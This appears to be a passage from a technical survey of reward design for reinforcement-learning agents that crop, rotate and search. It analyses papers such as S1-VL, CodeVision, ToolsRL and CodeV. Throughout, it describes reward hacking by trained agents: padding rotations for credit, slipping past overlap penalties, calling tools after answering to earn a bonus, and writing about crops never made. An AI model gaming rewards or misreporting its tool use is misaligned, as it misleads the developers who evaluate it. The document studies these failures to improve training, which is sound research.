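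The trained agent averaged 54.6% accuracy over five test sets and made 67.1% of the searches it was allowed. The untrained model with two compulsory searches averaged 51.6%, so Wu and colleagues conclude that their agent is more accurate with about a third fewer searches. That comparison mixes the effect of training with the effect of searching less. When they made the trained agent search twice on every question, it beat the untrained model by more than six points on both familiar and unfamiliar test sets, which puts it at about 58%. Searching a third less therefore lowered the trained agent's accuracy by roughly three points.

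Whether that is a good trade depends on what a search costs the operator. The agent cut its searches sensibly, making 88.5% of the allowed searches on a test built from recent news but 42.5% on a test of simple facts. Wu and colleagues found that lowering $P$ towards 0.6 suppressed searching further and also reduced accuracy. *DORA* (2026), which also favours correct rollouts with fewer searches, reports 9.7% fewer calls than earlier methods and up to 8.4% higher accuracy, but its training also rewards the quality of each search.

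### An efficiency score that ended tool use

ScienceOne AI (2026), in *S1-VL*, describes a case in which a charge for extra calls removed the useful calls too. S1-VL is a 32-billion-parameter model for scientific images that crops, enlarges and annotates them by writing Python. It had already learned from 72,000 example rollouts with image operations when reinforcement learning began. The first reward was

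$$R=0.5\,r_{\text{acc}}+0.3\,r_{\text{con}}+0.2\,r_{\text{tool}}$$

The accuracy term $r_{\text{acc}}$ was 1 for a correct answer. The consistency term $r_{\text{con}}$ averaged two verdicts from a judge model, one on whether the written reasoning supported the answer and one on whether the last crop showed enough to answer the question. The efficiency term $r_{\text{tool}}$ was highest for zero or one call and fell with each additional call, and the agent stopped calling tools.

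ScienceOne AI gives two causes. The agent could get a perfect efficiency score without calling any tools, so the reward itself gave it no reason to try one. Also, when the agent called a tool, the judge checked the crop. A direct answer skipped this check, so it was easier to get a high consistency score without tools.

The second cause probably contributed more to the collapse. A correct, well-reasoned direct answer earned 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.0. The same answer after one good crop also earned 1.0, so the efficiency term alone favored neither option. If the judge rejected the crop, the consistency score fell to 0.5 and the total to 0.85. A first call therefore could not increase the reward on any question the agent could answer directly. However, Kim and colleagues saw tool use collapse without any call penalty, so the efficiency term may not have been necessary.

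The revised reward is −1 for badly formatted output and otherwise

$$R=0.5\,r_{\text{acc}}+0.3\,r_{\text{con}}+0.1\,r_{\text{tool}}+0.1\,r_{\text{bonus}}$$

where $r_{\text{bonus}}$ is 1 if the rollout contains at least one call. The efficiency score is now 0 for no calls and 1 for one call, and for $n$ calls up to the limit of eight it follows a cosine:

$$r_{\text{tool}}=\tfrac12\Big(1+\cos\frac{(n-1)\pi}{7}\Big)$$

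| Calls | Efficiency score | Total added by efficiency and bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.195 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.16 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.10 |

An agent that makes eight calls still receives 0.10 more from these two terms than an agent that makes none. The penalty on extra calls has become mostly a bonus for using tools, whether or not the question needs one. A correct direct answer receives at most 0.8. If the agent adds one unnecessary crop and the judge rejects it, the total is still higher, at 0.5 + 0.15 + 0.2 = 0.85.

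The new reward also works against the model's earlier training, because it encourages tool calls on exactly the questions where that training had taught the model not to use tools. ScienceOne AI had found the example rollouts whose image operations contributed nothing and turned them into text-only examples, so that the model would learn when not to use tools. Without that step, the model called tools more often where they didn't help, and its accuracy on a medical benchmark fell from 58.4% to 51.4%.

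It is unclear how the paper's reward treats wrong answers. According to the text, a wrong answer sets the whole reward to 0, so the agent would get the bonus only for correct answers. The printed formula doesn't include this condition. It gives 0.5 to a wrong answer with sound reasoning and a good crop, and 0.3 to one with sound reasoning and no crop. Under this formula, training would reinforce cropping on questions that the agent always fails. A table in the paper also still describes the old efficiency score, which gives full marks for zero calls.

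ScienceOne AI offers training reward curves as evidence that the repair worked, and they are more stable under the new formula. However, the curves plot two different reward functions, and neither shows the number of tool calls. The finished model performs well, scoring 92.7% on V* and 91.4% on HR-Bench 4K. Skipping the final stage of reinforcement learning lowers the HR-Bench 4K score to 86.4%, but because that comparison removes the whole stage, it can't separate the effect of the bonus from that of the other reward terms or the extra training. ScienceOne AI also changed the efficiency score and added the bonus at the same time, so it is unclear which change restored tool use.

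### Charging only for some calls

S1-VL's first reward applied the same penalty per tool call on every question. Several designs try to penalize only unnecessary calls.

*Are Tools Always Beneficial?* (2026) trains one model in two modes. With the zoom tool switched on, a correct answer that uses it earns a tool reward of 1, and a wrong answer after a zoom receives −0.5 to penalize the wasted call. With the tool switched off, a correct answer without a zoom earns 1. Penalizing failed calls is risky early in training. At the 23.2% success rate that Su and colleagues measured for an untrained model, the tool reward for zooming averages 0.232 − 0.5 × 0.768 = −0.15, while ignoring the tool earns 0. The model must succeed in more than a third of its zooming rollouts before the tool reward favours zooming.

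*Beyond the Eye* (2026) adjusts the reward for tool use according to problem difficulty. Using a tool always earns less than direct reasoning on easy problems and more on hard ones. The share of easy problems on which the model called a tool fell from nearly 100% early in training to about 0.2%. The boundary between easy and hard has to move during training because hard problems become easy as the model improves.

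In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), a judge model labels a call necessary if a competent model could not have answered without that tool. The penalty has a weight of 0.5 and applies only to unnecessary calls. Necessary calls get no bonus, so the agent can't increase its reward just by adding calls. The judge receives the question, the type of tool and the input to the call. This is enough to reject a web search on a mathematics problem, but it would not be enough to judge a crop, because whether the agent needs to enlarge a sign depends on how small the sign is in the photograph.

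### Penalties for wasted crops

A reward can also target waste that a program can detect from the crop boxes alone. In *Learning to Persist in Visual Search*, Sarch, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL on VisualProbe questions with four reward terms: accuracy (weight 0.8), format (0.2), tool efficiency (0.15) and crop overlap (0.2).

The efficiency term lets the first call go free and then charges for each further call at a falling rate. With $c$ calls and $u=\max(c-1,0)$, it is

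$$r_{\text{eff}}=-\frac{(1+10u)^{0.15}-1}{1.5}$$

The penalty is 0.29 for two calls, 0.50 for five and 0.64 for ten. The second call therefore adds the most, while the tenth adds only about 0.02. S1-VL's cosine penalty barely increases at the second call and rises more steeply in the middle. A penalty that grows more slowly with each call suits visual search better, since an agent that has already looked in several places loses little by looking in one more. Sarch and colleagues also apply the penalty only to fully correct answers, and only if the group has at least two of them, so a single correct answer to a hard question is not penalized for its length.

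The crop-overlap term subtracts

$$p=f_{\text{same}}+\tfrac12\big(f_{\text{tiny}}+f_{\text{deep}}\big)$$

where each $f$ is a share of the rollout's valid crops:

- $f_{\text{same}}$ counts boxes that overlap an earlier box on the same image with an IoU of at least 0.90, where IoU is the shared area of two boxes divided by their joint area.
- $f_{\text{tiny}}$ counts boxes that cover less than 0.0002 of the image.
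- $f_{\text{deep}}$ counts crops that zoom further into the previous crop after two such steps in a row.

On the 48-megapixel street photograph, the size limit is 9,600 pixels. A tight crop of the sign has 16,000 pixels and passes, but a tight crop of a sign with half the area would count as too small. The repeat rule is easy to get around. Moving a box sideways by 6% of its width lowers the IoU to 0.89, so the agent could look at nearly the same region again without a charge.

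Sarch and colleagues use a variant of GRPO called GDPO, which divides each reward term by its own standard deviation within the group before applying the weights. If only one rollout in a group of eight repeats a crop, its overlap term becomes −2.65 regardless of how many crops it repeated, or −0.53 after weighting. A correct answer in a group where half the rollouts are correct contributes +0.8. The penalty is therefore large, but a correct rollout that receives it still scores higher than a wrong one in that group.

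They report no run without the crop penalty, and their agent's behaviour gives little sign that the penalty worked. Their main method is separate from the penalty. When the agent answers wrongly in training, the program deletes the answer, keeps the record of earlier crops and forces another tool call. A judge model found that the resulting agent returned to substantially the same region, without learning or checking anything, in 63.2% of its rollouts, compared with 1.9% under ordinary GDPO training. Either the forced retries outweighed the penalty, or the new boxes differed just enough to avoid it.

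The wasteful agent was also more accurate, scoring 66.0% on the hard part of VisualProbe against 50.0% for the agent from ordinary GDPO training. In the untrained model, 75.1% of failures came from giving up or answering too early. Ordinary training, whose reward included the efficiency penalty, reduced early stopping only slightly, from 29.2% of rollouts to 23.8%. Meanwhile, the share of rollouts that zoomed in on a target step by step fell from 28.8% to 7.4%, and the share that accepted an answer without checking it doubled to 16.8%. A penalty on tool calls would encourage both changes, but its contribution can't be measured without a run that omits it.

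Sarch and colleagues also varied how many tool calls each agent could make at test time. When the limit rose from two calls to ten, the persistent agent's overall score on VisualProbe rose from 65.2% to 70.3%, while the ordinary agent's score went from 63.3% to 62.7%. A penalty that only removes wasted calls from the ordinary agent would therefore make the persistent agent give fewer correct answers.

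## Rewarding required steps and penalising known exploits

A general bonus or penalty for tool calls applies whether or not the question needs a tool. Guo and colleagues avoid this problem by creating the need for a tool themselves. They rotate or flip an image before the agent sees it, record which operation would undo the change, and reward the agent for carrying out that operation.

They chose orientation because they consider cropping a weak test of tool use. They say tools usually add only 2 to 5 points of accuracy on the standard cropping benchmarks, and that reinforcement learning without tools can match that gain. Wrong orientation has a much larger effect. On OCRBench, which tests reading text in images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores 86.4% on upright images and 17.0% on the same images flipped vertically. Guo and colleagues also applied one of five transformations (a rotation by 90, 180 or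 270 degrees, or a horizontal or vertical flip) to 200 images and asked models to pick the right one from a list. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly, while people got every image right.

### The CodeVision reward

CodeVision manipulates images by writing Python. It first learns from about 5,000 example rollouts written by GPT-5, then trains with GRPO on about 40,000 questions. Each question comes with a list of required tools, chosen from three rotations, two flips and a crop. The list is empty if the question needs no tool. If the list includes the crop, the question also comes with the bounding box of the target region.

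The total reward for a rollout, with the paper's weights filled in, is

$$R=r_{\text{acc}}+0.1\,r_{\text{format}}+S_{\text{must}}+0.2\,S_{\text{sug}}-0.5\,(p_{\text{turns}}+p_{\text{crop}}+p_{\text{rotate}})$$

where $r_{\text{acc}}$ is 1 for a correct answer and $r_{\text{format}}$ is 1 for correct format. $S_{\text{must}}$ is the credit for must-use tools, added up over all turns, and $S_{\text{sug}}$ is the credit for "suggested" tools, which are optional but seem to help. Guo and colleagues call these two terms together the strategy reward. Each $p$ is 1 if the rollout incurs that penalty and 0 otherwise.

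If a question requires $N$ tools, each is worth $1/N$, so the total reward available for using them is the same however many are required. A rotation or flip earns its share only the first time the agent performs it correctly. A crop earns credit in proportion to how much it improves on the best IoU with the target box so far. Suppose a crop is the only required tool and the agent makes four, with IoUs of 0.3, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.7. They earn 0.3, 0.2, 0 and 0.2, which adds up to the best IoU of 0.7. Repeating a crop therefore earns nothing, but improving it slightly always earns a little. Guo and colleagues say that an agent might keep cropping for these small rewards long after it has found the answer.

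An agent gets a further bonus if it performs all the required operations in the right order, with no wrong or redundant steps. This rewards an agent more for picking the right rotation at once than for finding it by trial and error. The paper doesn't give the size of the bonus.

For suggested tools there is no list, so the method compares the eight rollouts on a question with each other:

$$r_{\text{nec}}=\max\big(0,\ \mathrm{acc}(G_{\text{tool}})-\mathrm{acc}(G_{\text{notool}})\big)$$

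Here $G_{\text{tool}}$ contains the rollouts that used an optional tool, such as contrast enhancement, $G_{\text{notool}}$ contains the rest, and $\mathrm{acc}$ is the share of correct answers in each. Correct rollouts that used the tool receive the bonus, but only if at most one rollout without the tool was correct. Suppose two of the three rollouts that enhance the contrast are correct, and one of the other five is. Then $r_{\text{nec}}$ = 2/3 − 1/5 = 0.47, and after weighting, each of the two correct rollouts that used the tool gains 0.09.

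Eight rollouts are too few for a reliable comparison. If four of them use an optional tool that has no effect, and each of the eight has a 20% chance of success, the rule still credits the tool about 32% of the time.

CodeVision also gives a bonus for any correct answer that follows an optional tool call, without a comparison to test whether the tool helped. DeepEyes uses the same kind of gated bonus, which has the same weakness on easy questions. Guo and colleagues show that correct answers with optional tools became more common during training, and they interpret this as a sign that the agent was discovering useful tools. The same curve would appear if the agent had learned to add a harmless operation to answers it would have got right anyway. The operations it learned to use include blurring, which usually removes detail.

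The three penalties target specific exploits:

- The turn limit applies when the agent spends more turns on tools than the number of required tools plus one. Guo and colleagues added it because agents could learn to call every rotation in sequence.
- The poor-reasoning penalty applies to a correct answer that relies on a crop with an IoU below 0.1.
- The inappropriate-tool penalty applies when the agent rotates or flips an image that needs no tool.

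### One photograph turned on its side

Suppose the market-street photograph arrives sideways and needs a 90-degree rotation, and the sign is large enough to read without a crop. Leaving aside the exact-sequence bonus, the rewards are:

| Rollout | Without penalties | With penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rotation at once, right answer | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| All three rotations tried, right answer | 2.1 | 1.6 |
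| Correct rotation, wrong answer | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| No rotation, right answer | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The best rollout earns 1 for the answer, 0.1 for format and 1.0 for the rotation. Without penalties, an agent that tries every rotation earns just as much, so an agent that is unsure of the orientation has no reason to look carefully before it acts. With penalties, the third tool turn reduces the reward by 0.5. On an upright photograph that needs no tool, a correct answer earns 1.1 if given directly, 0.6 after one rotation and 0.1 after two, because the second rotation also exceeds the turn limit.

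The turn limit may still be too weak for an agent that can't recognise orientation, and untrained models were roughly at that level in the 200-image test. If such an agent guesses among the five transformations, two attempts stay within the limit and earn 0.4 in must-use credit on average. Five attempts earn the full 1.0, or 0.5 after the penalty, so trying all five is still the better policy. The limit also applies to turns, not operations, and CodeVision can put several operations into one piece of code.

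In the last two rows of the table, an agent that rotates the photograph but misreads the sign gets the same total reward as one that reads the sign without rotating the photograph, so GRPO gives them the same advantage. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe this as a general problem with adding rewards before comparing rollouts, because different combinations of successes can give the same total. Their remedy, the GRPO variant that Sarch and colleagues used, normalises each reward separately.

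Separate normalisation doesn't reliably favour the correct answer here. For example, a group of eight rollouts might include two that rotate and answer correctly, four that rotate and answer wrongly, and two that answer correctly without rotating. Half the group is correct, so accuracy contributes +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Three quarters of the group rotated, so rotating contributes +0.58 and not rotating contributes −1.73. The wrong answers total −0.42 and the correct answers without a rotation total −0.73. GDPO breaks the tie in favour of the wrong answers because the penalty for missing a reward grows with the share of the group that earned it.

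Liu and colleagues also recommend rewarding an easier objective only when the agent has met the harder one. They found that a model often maximises a much easier objective even if the designer gives it less weight. Rotating a photograph is probably easier than reading the sign in it. If CodeVision rewarded the rotation only after a correct answer, the wrong answer would earn 0.1 and the correct one without a rotation 1.1. This would have the same drawback as DeepEyes's gated bonus, because an agent that still fails most questions would get almost no credit for learning to rotate.

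### When a penalty has no effect

GRPO compares each rollout only with the others in its group, so a penalty that all of them incur disappears. If every reward falls by the same amount $c$, the mean falls by $c$ too, and

$$(r_i-c)-(\bar r-c)=r_i-\bar r$$

The standard deviation doesn't change either. Suppose all eight rollouts on the sideways photograph try every rotation, and four then answer correctly. Without the penalty, the rewards are 2.1 and 1.1, and with it they are 1.6 and 0.6. In both cases the advantages are +1 and −1. If all eight answer correctly, every advantage is zero. GDPO doesn't help, because a term with the same value in every rollout normalises to zero.

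The turn limit therefore works only if at least one rollout in the group stays within it. Once the agent always tries every rotation, the penalty can't change that. This is another reason to start from good example rollouts, which make it likely that early groups contain some short attempts.

The penalty for exceeding the turn limit is also all-or-nothing. Although the paper refers to "any" turn beyond the limit, it restricts each penalty to 0 or 1, so a rollout with ten tool turns loses the same 0.5 as a rollout with three. On a question that requires only a crop, a third crop increases the total reward only if it raises the best IoU by more than 0.5. From the fourth crop on, any improvement increases the reward because no further penalty applies, so the agent again has an incentive to keep tightening the crop.

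The poor-reasoning penalty can also punish sound work. The 800 by 600 crop in the earlier street-sign example led to a correct answer, but its IoU is only 0.03 because the sign fills so little of it. Under CodeVision's rules, that rollout earns 1 + 0.1 + 0.03 − 0.5 = 0.63, while a lucky guess without any crop earns 1.1. To avoid the penalty, a crop that contains the whole sign can have at most ten times the sign's area, for example 400 by 400 pixels in a photograph 8,000 pixels wide. Such a crop requires precise coordinates, and Guo and colleagues show a case in which the agent missed the target altogether because its coordinates were slightly off.

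### What the ablation measured

Guo and colleagues trained two further versions of the seven-billion-parameter model, one without the strategy reward and one without the penalties. They tested both on V*, on transformed OCRBench images and on their own benchmark, MVToolBench. Its questions are about text that covers less than 0.01% of the image, and every image is rotated or flipped, so the agent has to correct the orientation and then crop.

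| Model | V* | OCRBench, 90° rotation | OCRBench, vertical flip | MVToolBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 74.6 | 70.2 | 17.0 | 18.1 |
| Fine-tuning only | 71.7 | 57.0 | 35.8 | 26.6 |
| Full reward | 83.7 | 72.3 | 67.4 | 60.1 |
| No strategy reward | 78.5 | 60.9 | 61.5 | 50.7 |
| No penalties | 71.2 | 68.3 | 66.3 | 55.9 |

(The paper's ablation table labels the rotated images as turned by 180 degrees, but the scores for the untrained and full models match the 90-degree column of its main results. The difference matters. Training added 2.1 points at 90 degrees and 15.1 at 180.)

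Without the penalties, the V* score falls by 12.5 points, to slightly below that of the untrained model. The agent may have learned to rotate images for credit, which would only make questions about V*'s ordinary photographs harder. The smaller fall on MVToolBench, where every image needs correcting, fits that explanation.

The ablation can't confirm it, because Guo and colleagues removed all three penalties together and measured accuracy, not how often the agents cheated. A count of rotations on V* would have shown whether the penalties reduced the behaviour they target. The paper illustrates reward hacking with one rollout from the model trained without penalties. The agent rotates the image correctly in its first turn, then applies more orientation tools, spoils the image and fails the question. Their 2026 conference supplement repeats this example and adds no others. Under the stated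 formula, the extra rotations in that rollout added no reward, because the agent had already received the credit for the correct one. The agent was probably repeating a routine that had increased its reward on average over many training images.

The strategy reward contributed less than the paper's emphasis on it suggests. Training with the full reward raised the MVToolBench score by 33.5 points over the fine-tuned model, and training without the strategy reward still raised it by 24.1. In *Pixel Reasoner*, an outcome reward drove tool use to zero, but many of those questions didn't need a tool. When the agent can hardly answer without a tool, rewarding correct answers already encourages tool use. The run without the strategy reward still had the penalties, including the one that checks crops against the target box, and Guo and colleagues report no run with the outcome reward alone.

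### Teaching the tool before the answer

Dong, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning*, also check tool calls against known targets, but they separate this from training on answers. Their method, ToolsRL, uses no example rollouts and trains Qwen2.5-VL-7B to zoom, rotate, flip, and draw points and lines. For the first 200 steps, the reward depends only on tool use and format. For the next 200, it depends only on the answer and format, and tool calls are optional.

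In the first stage, the agent has to produce the right view of the image and then report which view is the right one. A typical task asks it to zoom in on an object and name the zoom call that found it. The reward is

$$R=\tfrac12\big(R_{\text{global}}+R_{\text{answer}}\big)+R_{\text{format}}$$

where $R_{\text{global}}$ is the score of the best view anywhere in the rollout and $R_{\text{answer}}$ is the score of the view that the agent names. If the agent tries all three rotations of a sideways photograph, the global half is 1, but the agent gets the other half only if it can tell which result is upright. CodeVision charges an agent for trying every rotation, whereas ToolsRL lets it try them all and withholds half the credit if it can't recognise the correct one.

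The two methods also score crops differently. ToolsRL uses

$$\mathrm{ModF1}=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+0.1\,FP+FN}$$

where $TP$ is the area that the crop shares with the target, $FP$ is the part of the crop outside the target, and $FN$ is the part of the target that the crop missed. The weight of 0.1 reflects the view that extra background does little harm. The 800 by 600 crop of the street sign, which has an IoU of 0.03, scores 0.41 by this formula. A crop of the whole photograph still scores less than 0.01, so the agent can't collect the reward by selecting everything. (Dong and colleagues also mention an IoU threshold of 0.5 without explaining how it enters the score. If it applied to whole crops, the loose one would earn nothing.) When they raised the weight from 0.1 to 1, VisualProbe accuracy fell from 46.3% to 42.9% and the agent made fewer calls.

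Dong and colleagues tested the two-stage design against several single-stage rewards. In their rotated-document test, 70% of the pages are rotated or flipped, and near matches earn partial credit.

| Reward | Rotated documents | V*, single object | VisualProbe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 50.2 | 78.2 | 28.4 |
| Answer only | 62.6 | 93.0 | 41.9 |
| Answer and gated tool bonus | 71.1 | 92.2 | 44.1 |
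| Answer and tool supervision together | 58.1 | 90.2 | 41.4 |
| Tool supervision first, then answer | 77.3 | 95.6 | 46.5 |

Combining tool supervision with the answer reward in one stage did worse than rewarding the answer alone. Dong and colleagues report that agents trained on the combination often reverted to reasoning in text. The two-stage version scored 14.7 points higher than the answer reward alone on rotated documents, but only 2.6 points higher on V*, a difference of three questions out of 115. As with CodeVision, tool supervision helps most where the designers have made a tool necessary. Some of the gain may also come from longer training, since the two stages total 400 steps, twice as many as the single-stage runs if those lasted 200.

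CodeVision also combines the two kinds of reward in one stage, apparently with success. Its model first learns to use tools by imitation, and when Guo and colleagues skipped that step, training did not meaningfully improve the model. Both results suggest that an agent needs some skill with its tools before a combined reward is useful. CodeVision's model gets that skill from examples written by a stronger model, and ToolsRL's gets it from a stage of practice.

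Tool supervision created its own shortcut. When Dong and colleagues mixed upright images into the first stage, the agent often named the original image as the correct view, even when that image was rotated or flipped. Upright images were much easier, so the agent was rewarded for this answer often enough that it became a habit. Dong and colleagues removed the upright images from that stage instead of adding a penalty. The score on rotated documents rose from 67.1 to 79.4, and the number of calls per question fell from 6.98 to 4.26. The change was risky because the agent then saw no images in the first stage that it should leave alone, but it mostly learned to do so anyway. On tests with ordinary photographs, rotations and flips made up about 5% of its tool calls.

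Dong and colleagues also examined rollouts trained with the gated bonus from DeepEyes. The agent often gave its answer before it used the tools, which they describe as reward hacking. Tool calls made after the answer can't have influenced it, but the bonus still rewards them.

### An allowance that grows with the task

Text agents that operate online services face the same choice between rewarding required calls and charging for extra ones. Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesize and Reward*, trained such agents on simulated banks, calendars, shops and other services. Every task comes with a reference list of calls. The coverage term measures what share of the list the agent completes, and counts a call only if the calls it depends on came first. Coverage alone encourages long rollouts, because an extra call may match another item on the list and can never lower the score.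 The reward therefore subtracts, with a weight of 0.15,

$$\alpha\cdot\frac{\max(0,\;n-B)}{B},\qquad B=n_{\text{ref}}+\lceil\beta\,n_{\text{ref}}\rceil$$

where $n$ is the number of calls the agent made, $n_{\text{ref}}$ is the number on the list, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.5. The budget $B$ is two calls for a one-call task, three for a two-call task and six for a four-call task. For one or two required steps, this matches CodeVision's allowance of one extra turn. The charge itself works differently, because it grows with every call over the budget. If all the rollouts in a group overrun by different amounts, the training still favours the shorter ones.

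The penalty for exceeding the call budget is small. On a four-call task, each call over the budget lowers the reward by 0.0125, while completing one more item on the list adds 0.125 in coverage, so it would take ten extra calls to cancel out the gain from one more match. Another reward term, with a weight of 0.2, does more to discourage irrelevant calls by measuring the share of the agent's calls that use a tool named in the list. Adding one irrelevant call to four good ones lowers this term's contribution by 0.04.

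Abdelaziz and colleagues tested the budget on BFCL Multi-Turn, a benchmark of tasks that need several function calls. A four-billion-parameter model scored 29.0% with the full reward and 25.0% without the efficiency penalty. When they allowed no calls beyond the reference number, it scored 22.4%, lower than without the penalty. They argue that harder tasks need some calls to gather information, and that a strict budget penalises these calls.

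The differences may partly reflect variation between training runs. When Abdelaziz and colleagues repeated the training with the same reward but with conversations written by another model, the same score fell to 22.6%. The strict budget again scored about three points below both alternatives on a second benchmark, but slightly above both on a third.

For tasks that need no tool, one reward scheme gives the agent 1 if it makes no calls and 0 if it makes any. CodeVision penalises only rotations and flips on such tasks, so an agent that adjusts the contrast of an upright photograph avoids the penalty and can still receive the bonus for optional tools.

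### When nobody can list the required tools

CodeVision can list the required tools because its designers transformed the images themselves and took the crop boxes from annotated datasets. Many visual tasks have no such record. Sharpening a faint chart, raising its contrast or cropping it more closely might each make it readable, so none of these steps is required. Guo and colleagues say that relying on a must-use list is a limitation and suggest extending the list to tools that are likely to help. In *ToolVision*, Mao, Sun and colleagues (2026) object that a list fixes in advance which tools the agent will learn to use, and that every new tool needs new rules and annotations.

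Mao and colleagues instead measure whether tools help their own model on each question. After fine-tuning and before reinforcement learning, they sample sixteen answers without tools and keep the questions with at most eight correct. They then sample eight rollouts in which tools are available but optional. If at least two of these are correct after using a tool and at most one is correct without, the question gets a weight $w$ of 0.5. A single correct rollout with a tool gives it a weight of 0.2. Questions that the model usually answers without tools get 0. The reward is

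$$R=R_{\text{acc}}+0.2\,R_{\text{proto}}+w\,R_{\text{mut}}-0.05\,\max(0,\,n-6)$$

where $R_{\text{proto}}$ checks the format, $n$ is the number of calls, and $R_{\text{mut}}$ is 1 for a correct answer that used at least one tool without execution errors. CodeVision's list specifies which tool the agent should use. Here any tool will do, and the measurement decides only whether tool use deserves a reward on that question.

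Luck can distort these labels. Suppose the model can't solve a four-option multiple-choice question and guesses in all eight rollouts, using a tool each time. It has a 63% chance of guessing correctly at least twice, which would give the question the highest weight even though the tool contributed nothing. The labels also stay fixed during training, while the model may learn to answer some questions without tools, as DeepEyes did.

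To see whether the selection mattered, Mao and colleagues gave every question the same weight of 0.2. The agent scored lower on all nine benchmarks, with 77.0% on V* instead of 85.9%. It also made more needless rotations and flips and redisplayed the unchanged image more often. Part of the gap could come from the smaller bonus on questions that strongly needed a tool, which fell from 0.5 to 0.2.

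ToolVision and the eight-billion-parameter CodeVision start from the same model, but ToolVision scores higher on both V* (85.9% against 82.4%) and HR-Bench 4K (81.4% against 77.1%). The reward may not be the cause, because ToolVision can also call programs that read text, count objects and locate an object from a description. It uses the object locator on 72% of V* questions and has almost stopped choosing crop coordinates itself, the step where CodeVision sometimes made mistakes.

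Long, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Making Every Tool Call Count*, keep a list but write down what the agent has to find out, not the exact steps. For the street sign, the goal would be to read the number above the blue door, and the agent could choose its own crop. A stronger model drafts the goals from the agent's own early rollouts, and each goal also names the expected tool. During training a judge model decides which goal each call serves. With $N$ goals, the process reward is

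$$R=\frac{1}{N}\Big((1-\lambda_g)H_{\text{info}}+\lambda_g H_{\text{goal}}-\lambda_g M-\lambda_d D\Big)$$

where $H_{\text{goal}}$ counts the goals that the agent pursued, $H_{\text{info}}$ the required facts that it extracted, $M$ the calls that served no listed goal and $D$ the repeated calls for the same goal. The $\lambda$ values set the balance. Unlike CodeVision's turn limit, the charges grow with every wasted call. A second crop counts as a repeat even if the first one missed the sign, so a retry pays off only if the missing fact is worth more than the charge.

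Long and colleagues measured how often their models made redundant tool calls, which their penalty is meant to discourage. In a sample of 300 rollouts per model, 13.5% of calls were redundant after training without the penalty, and 1.0% after training with it. A judge model assigned these labels, and people who checked 100 judged cases agreed with it on 97%. This drop is much better evidence that the penalty works on its target than a change in accuracy would be. The most common remaining fault was choosing the wrong tool.

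Cutting unnecessary tool calls barely changed accuracy. The agent averaged 69.7% over seven benchmarks with 1.55 calls per question, while an agent rewarded only for correct answers averaged 69.6% with 3.11. The two agents learned from different questions, so the reward may not explain the whole difference in calls.

Long and colleagues also tested whether the habit carries over to a new tool. They trained an agent only on search tasks and then gave it a zoom tool. Its average on V* and the two HR-Bench sets rose from 75.0% to 82.3%, and it made fewer calls. But the untrained model scores about 81.4% on these tests without tools, so most of the gain probably came from no longer searching the web for details already in the photograph.

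Penalties for trial and error do the most harm when tools are unfamiliar. *Toolcompass* (2026) distinguishes trying tools that could plausibly do the job, which teaches the agent how a new tool behaves, from trying unrelated tools, which only uses up turns. It groups tools by function and steers the agent's attempts towards the right group. CodeVision's turn limit counts both kinds of trial the same way.

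## Rewarding the evidence a tool returns

An agent can call the right tool on the right question and still crop the wrong place. If the answer comes out right anyway, neither an answer reward nor a tool bonus penalizes the mistake. Hou and colleagues argue that this gap causes much of the reward hacking in vision agents. They also point out that every early rollout on a hard question may score zero, so an agent that found the right region but misread it gets no credit for finding it.

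Their remedy is to score the tool's output. CodeVision's IoU reward also does this, but it needs an annotated box for every target. S1-VL's judge checks only the last crop.

### How often the crops contain the target

Hou and colleagues first measured the problem on V*. For each correct answer, they gave GPT-4o the question and each of the agent's crops, and asked whether the crop clearly showed any object mentioned in the question. They counted the tool use as faithful if at least one crop did. By this test, tool use was faithful in 57% of DeepEyes's correct answers and 43% of Pixel Reasoner's. The other correct answers must have come from the full photograph, hints in the answer options or luck.

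The test is lenient, since a crop of either object passes on V*'s 76 questions about the relative position of two objects. The paper gives two CodeV rollouts as examples of unfaithful tool use, and both would probably pass. In one, the question is which side of a woman a mailbox is on, and the first crop shows the woman but not the mailbox. In the other, the agent first crops a person, leaving out the recycling bin it was asked about, then selects about 73% of the photograph. The test can also be too strict, because a crop that misses the target sometimes helps, such as a crop of a clearer sign next to blurry text.

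The full results give the share of all questions on which an agent was both correct and faithful. Hou and colleagues trained the agent CodeV, and Thyme is an earlier agent that also manipulates images by writing code.

| Agent | V*: correct | V*: correct and faithful | HR-Bench 4K: correct | HR-Bench 4K: correct and faithful | HR-Bench 8K: correct | HR-Bench 8K: correct and faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
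| Pixel Reasoner | 79.6 | 34.1 | 70.1 | 20.1 | 68.5 | 7.6 |
| DeepEyes | 84.8 | 49.7 | 73.1 | 24.7 | 69.1 | 6.7 |
| Thyme | 82.7 | 7.0 | 76.8 | 1.0 | 71.2 | 1.2 |
| CodeV | 84.8 | 68.0 | 76.1 | 33.5 | 71.3 | 13.3 |

CodeV is the most faithful agent on every test, but not always the most accurate. Thyme has the highest accuracy at 4K, even though it called a visual tool in fewer than 10% of its rollouts and often wrote about a cropped image that it had never made. From V* to HR-Bench 8K, CodeV's accuracy falls by 13.5 points while its faithful share falls by 54.7 points. Hou and colleagues attribute the drop to the difficulty of finding small targets in very large photographs. That explains the bad crops but not why CodeV still answered correctly after making them. Either the agent didn't need the crops, or GPT-4o failed to recognise relevant ones, which is plausible on HR-Bench's questions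 about maps and charts.

### A reward for what the crop shows

CodeV learns by a method called Tool-Aware Policy Optimization, which adds a score for tool outputs to the score for the answer:

$$R=\lambda_{\text{acc}}\,r_{\text{acc}}+\lambda_{\text{tool}}\cdot\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}r_k$$

Here $K$ is the number of tool calls and $r_k$ is a judge model's score for the output of call $k$. The weight $\lambda_{\text{tool}}$ is smaller than $\lambda_{\text{acc}}$, so the answer still counts most toward the reward. The reward averages the tool scores, so ten good crops add no more to it than one equally good crop.

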